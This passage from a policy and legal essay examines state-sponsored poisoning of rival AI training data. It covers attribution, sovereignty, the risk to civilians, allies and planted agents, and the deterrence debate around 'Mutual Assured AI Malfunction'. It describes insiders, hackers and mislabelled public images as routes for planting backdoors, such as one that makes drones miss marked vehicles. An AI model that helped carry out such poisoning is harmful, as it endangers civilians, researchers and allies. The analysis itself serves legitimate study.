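If a military hacker is ordered only to copy a dataset but also corrupts it, the state is still responsible. According to the commission's commentary, reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights organisation, this rule doesn't extend to private people, whose unauthorised acts raise separate problems. For a hired hacker, the state's responsibility would depend on whether the corruption was part of the job and how closely the state controlled the operation.

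### Whether the route changes legality

Under international law, a state that orders training data corrupted for a given purpose bears much the same responsibility whether an engineer, a hacker or someone posting on a website carries out the order. In practice, the routes differ mostly in how hard it is to prove the state's involvement, since investigators may find the engineer or the server without finding the order.

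There is one likely exception. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, takes the view that a state agent who enters another country and plants malware there with a USB stick violates that country's sovereignty. It treats remote hacking as harder to classify. An officer sent into a foreign laboratory would therefore be on weaker legal ground than a hacker at home, at least in the view of states that treat sovereignty as a rule.

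The route also affects which national laws the people involved break. A recruited Chinese engineer could face trial in China for espionage or sabotage. Hacking is a crime in most countries, though American computer crime law exempts authorised work by US intelligence agencies. Posting wrongly captioned pictures on a public site may break only the site's terms of use. Poisoning public sources may therefore carry the least legal risk for the person who does it, but it also gives them the least control over who collects the data and who gets hurt.

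### Effects that planners can't confirm

A lawful operation may still be useless if commanders can't rely on it. Suppose an agency has planted a backdoor that should stop a rival's drones from recognising vehicles with a certain marking. A convoy with that marking can drive directly beneath the drones or take a longer road. On the direct road, it loses no vehicles if the backdoor works and 20 if it has failed. It loses five on the longer road in either case. The direct road is the better choice only if the backdoor has more than a 75% chance of working, because at 75% the expected loss there is also five vehicles (20 × 0.25).

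Without access to the finished model, planners could hardly justify such a high estimate. They would need to know that the developer used the poisoned data, that the backdoor survived later training and that the rival hadn't replaced the model since. An agent still working in the laboratory might find out, or a hacker might steal a copy to test, but either attempt would risk discovery.

Planners who want only a general loss of accuracy have less need to check, since any extra mistakes may help. Conti warns them not to claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", only that it may make it more likely. But if they can't predict the mistakes, they can't judge the danger to civilians, so they can't properly apply the proportionality test that Conti recommends.

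### Harm to civilians, allies and colleagues

Military and civilian systems increasingly share data and equipment. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), which examines the legal questions raised by strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, notes that armies run AI on infrastructure that civilians also depend on. Training data can be shared too. A collection of street photographs might help train a reconnaissance drone, a delivery robot and a system that gives ambulances priority at traffic lights.

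If an agency poisoned that collection, it would also have to decide whether to warn its allies. A warning would give more people the chance to leak the secret, but without one, allied drones might learn the same mistakes. Bobenrieth's panel discussed the legal problems of relying on intelligence from an ally's AI system. An ally that didn't know its model was faulty could send the United States false reports caused by the United States' own operation.

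Rivals could retaliate in kind. Conti acknowledges that the United States is particularly exposed, because its military and defence companies use open, commercial and foreign data. The Pentagon has relied on online gig workers to label data for drones, according to reporting that Kwik cites. If international law allows the United States to sabotage Chinese AI research, it also allows China to sabotage American research on the same terms.

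If the poisoning were discovered, the people closest to the data would be in the most danger. The agent could face prison or execution, and investigators might suspect everyone who had worked on the same files. If the sponsor had recruited the agent at an American university, China might dismiss or interrogate hundreds of other researchers with American degrees. A ruthless sponsor might welcome the disruption, but it would also make studying abroad more dangerous for researchers and make them harder to recruit.

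The covert action law requires the president to have a written plan for responding if such an operation becomes public, but it doesn't require the plan to protect the agent or the agent's colleagues.

### Secrecy and deterrence

Conti expects data poisoning to help in two ways. Hidden backdoors would make a rival's systems fail, and loss of trust in AI would make the rival's commanders hesitate or return to slower human decisions. These aims conflict. Commanders won't lose trust because of a backdoor they don't know about, and if they suspect one, they will probably inspect the data, retrain the model or stop using it. An agency could wait until the backdoor had made the system fail before letting the rival find out, but it would then get the benefits one after the other, and probably only once.

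The same problem arises when a state wants the threat of sabotage to restrain a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on that threat. It argues that any state close to gaining decisive power through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

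The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly serious actions. The first is spying, and the second is covert sabotage, in which insiders might tamper with training data or hackers might spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres. Poisoning is one of the lower steps, so the threat doesn't depend on it alone.

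In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned both the nuclear analogy and whether sabotage could reliably stop a determined rival. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may misjudge how far a rival has got, and so act too late or attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or precise red lines.

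Even if the general argument about deterrence is right, data poisoning seems a poor way to deter a rival. A rival that sees a power station fail can guess why, but it may mistake a poisoned model for an ordinary engineering failure and try again. A state could announce, without giving details, that it can poison data, but the rival would then have a reason to check its data more carefully, which might expose backdoors already in place.

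Threatening sabotage could also weaken the legal case for it. In Corn and Jensen's analysis, legality depends largely on whether a state intends to dictate another's choices. Secretly reducing a drone's accuracy might not show that intent, but threatening to ruin a country's AI programme unless it slows down comes much closer. Threatening to bomb its data centres could violate the UN Charter, which forbids threats of force as well as its use.

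Deterrence also requires the rival to believe that holding back will spare it. Poison planted in advance weakens that belief because it stays in the data even if the rival complies. The sponsor could offer to say which records to remove, but that would reveal how it had reached them and might identify the person who planted them.
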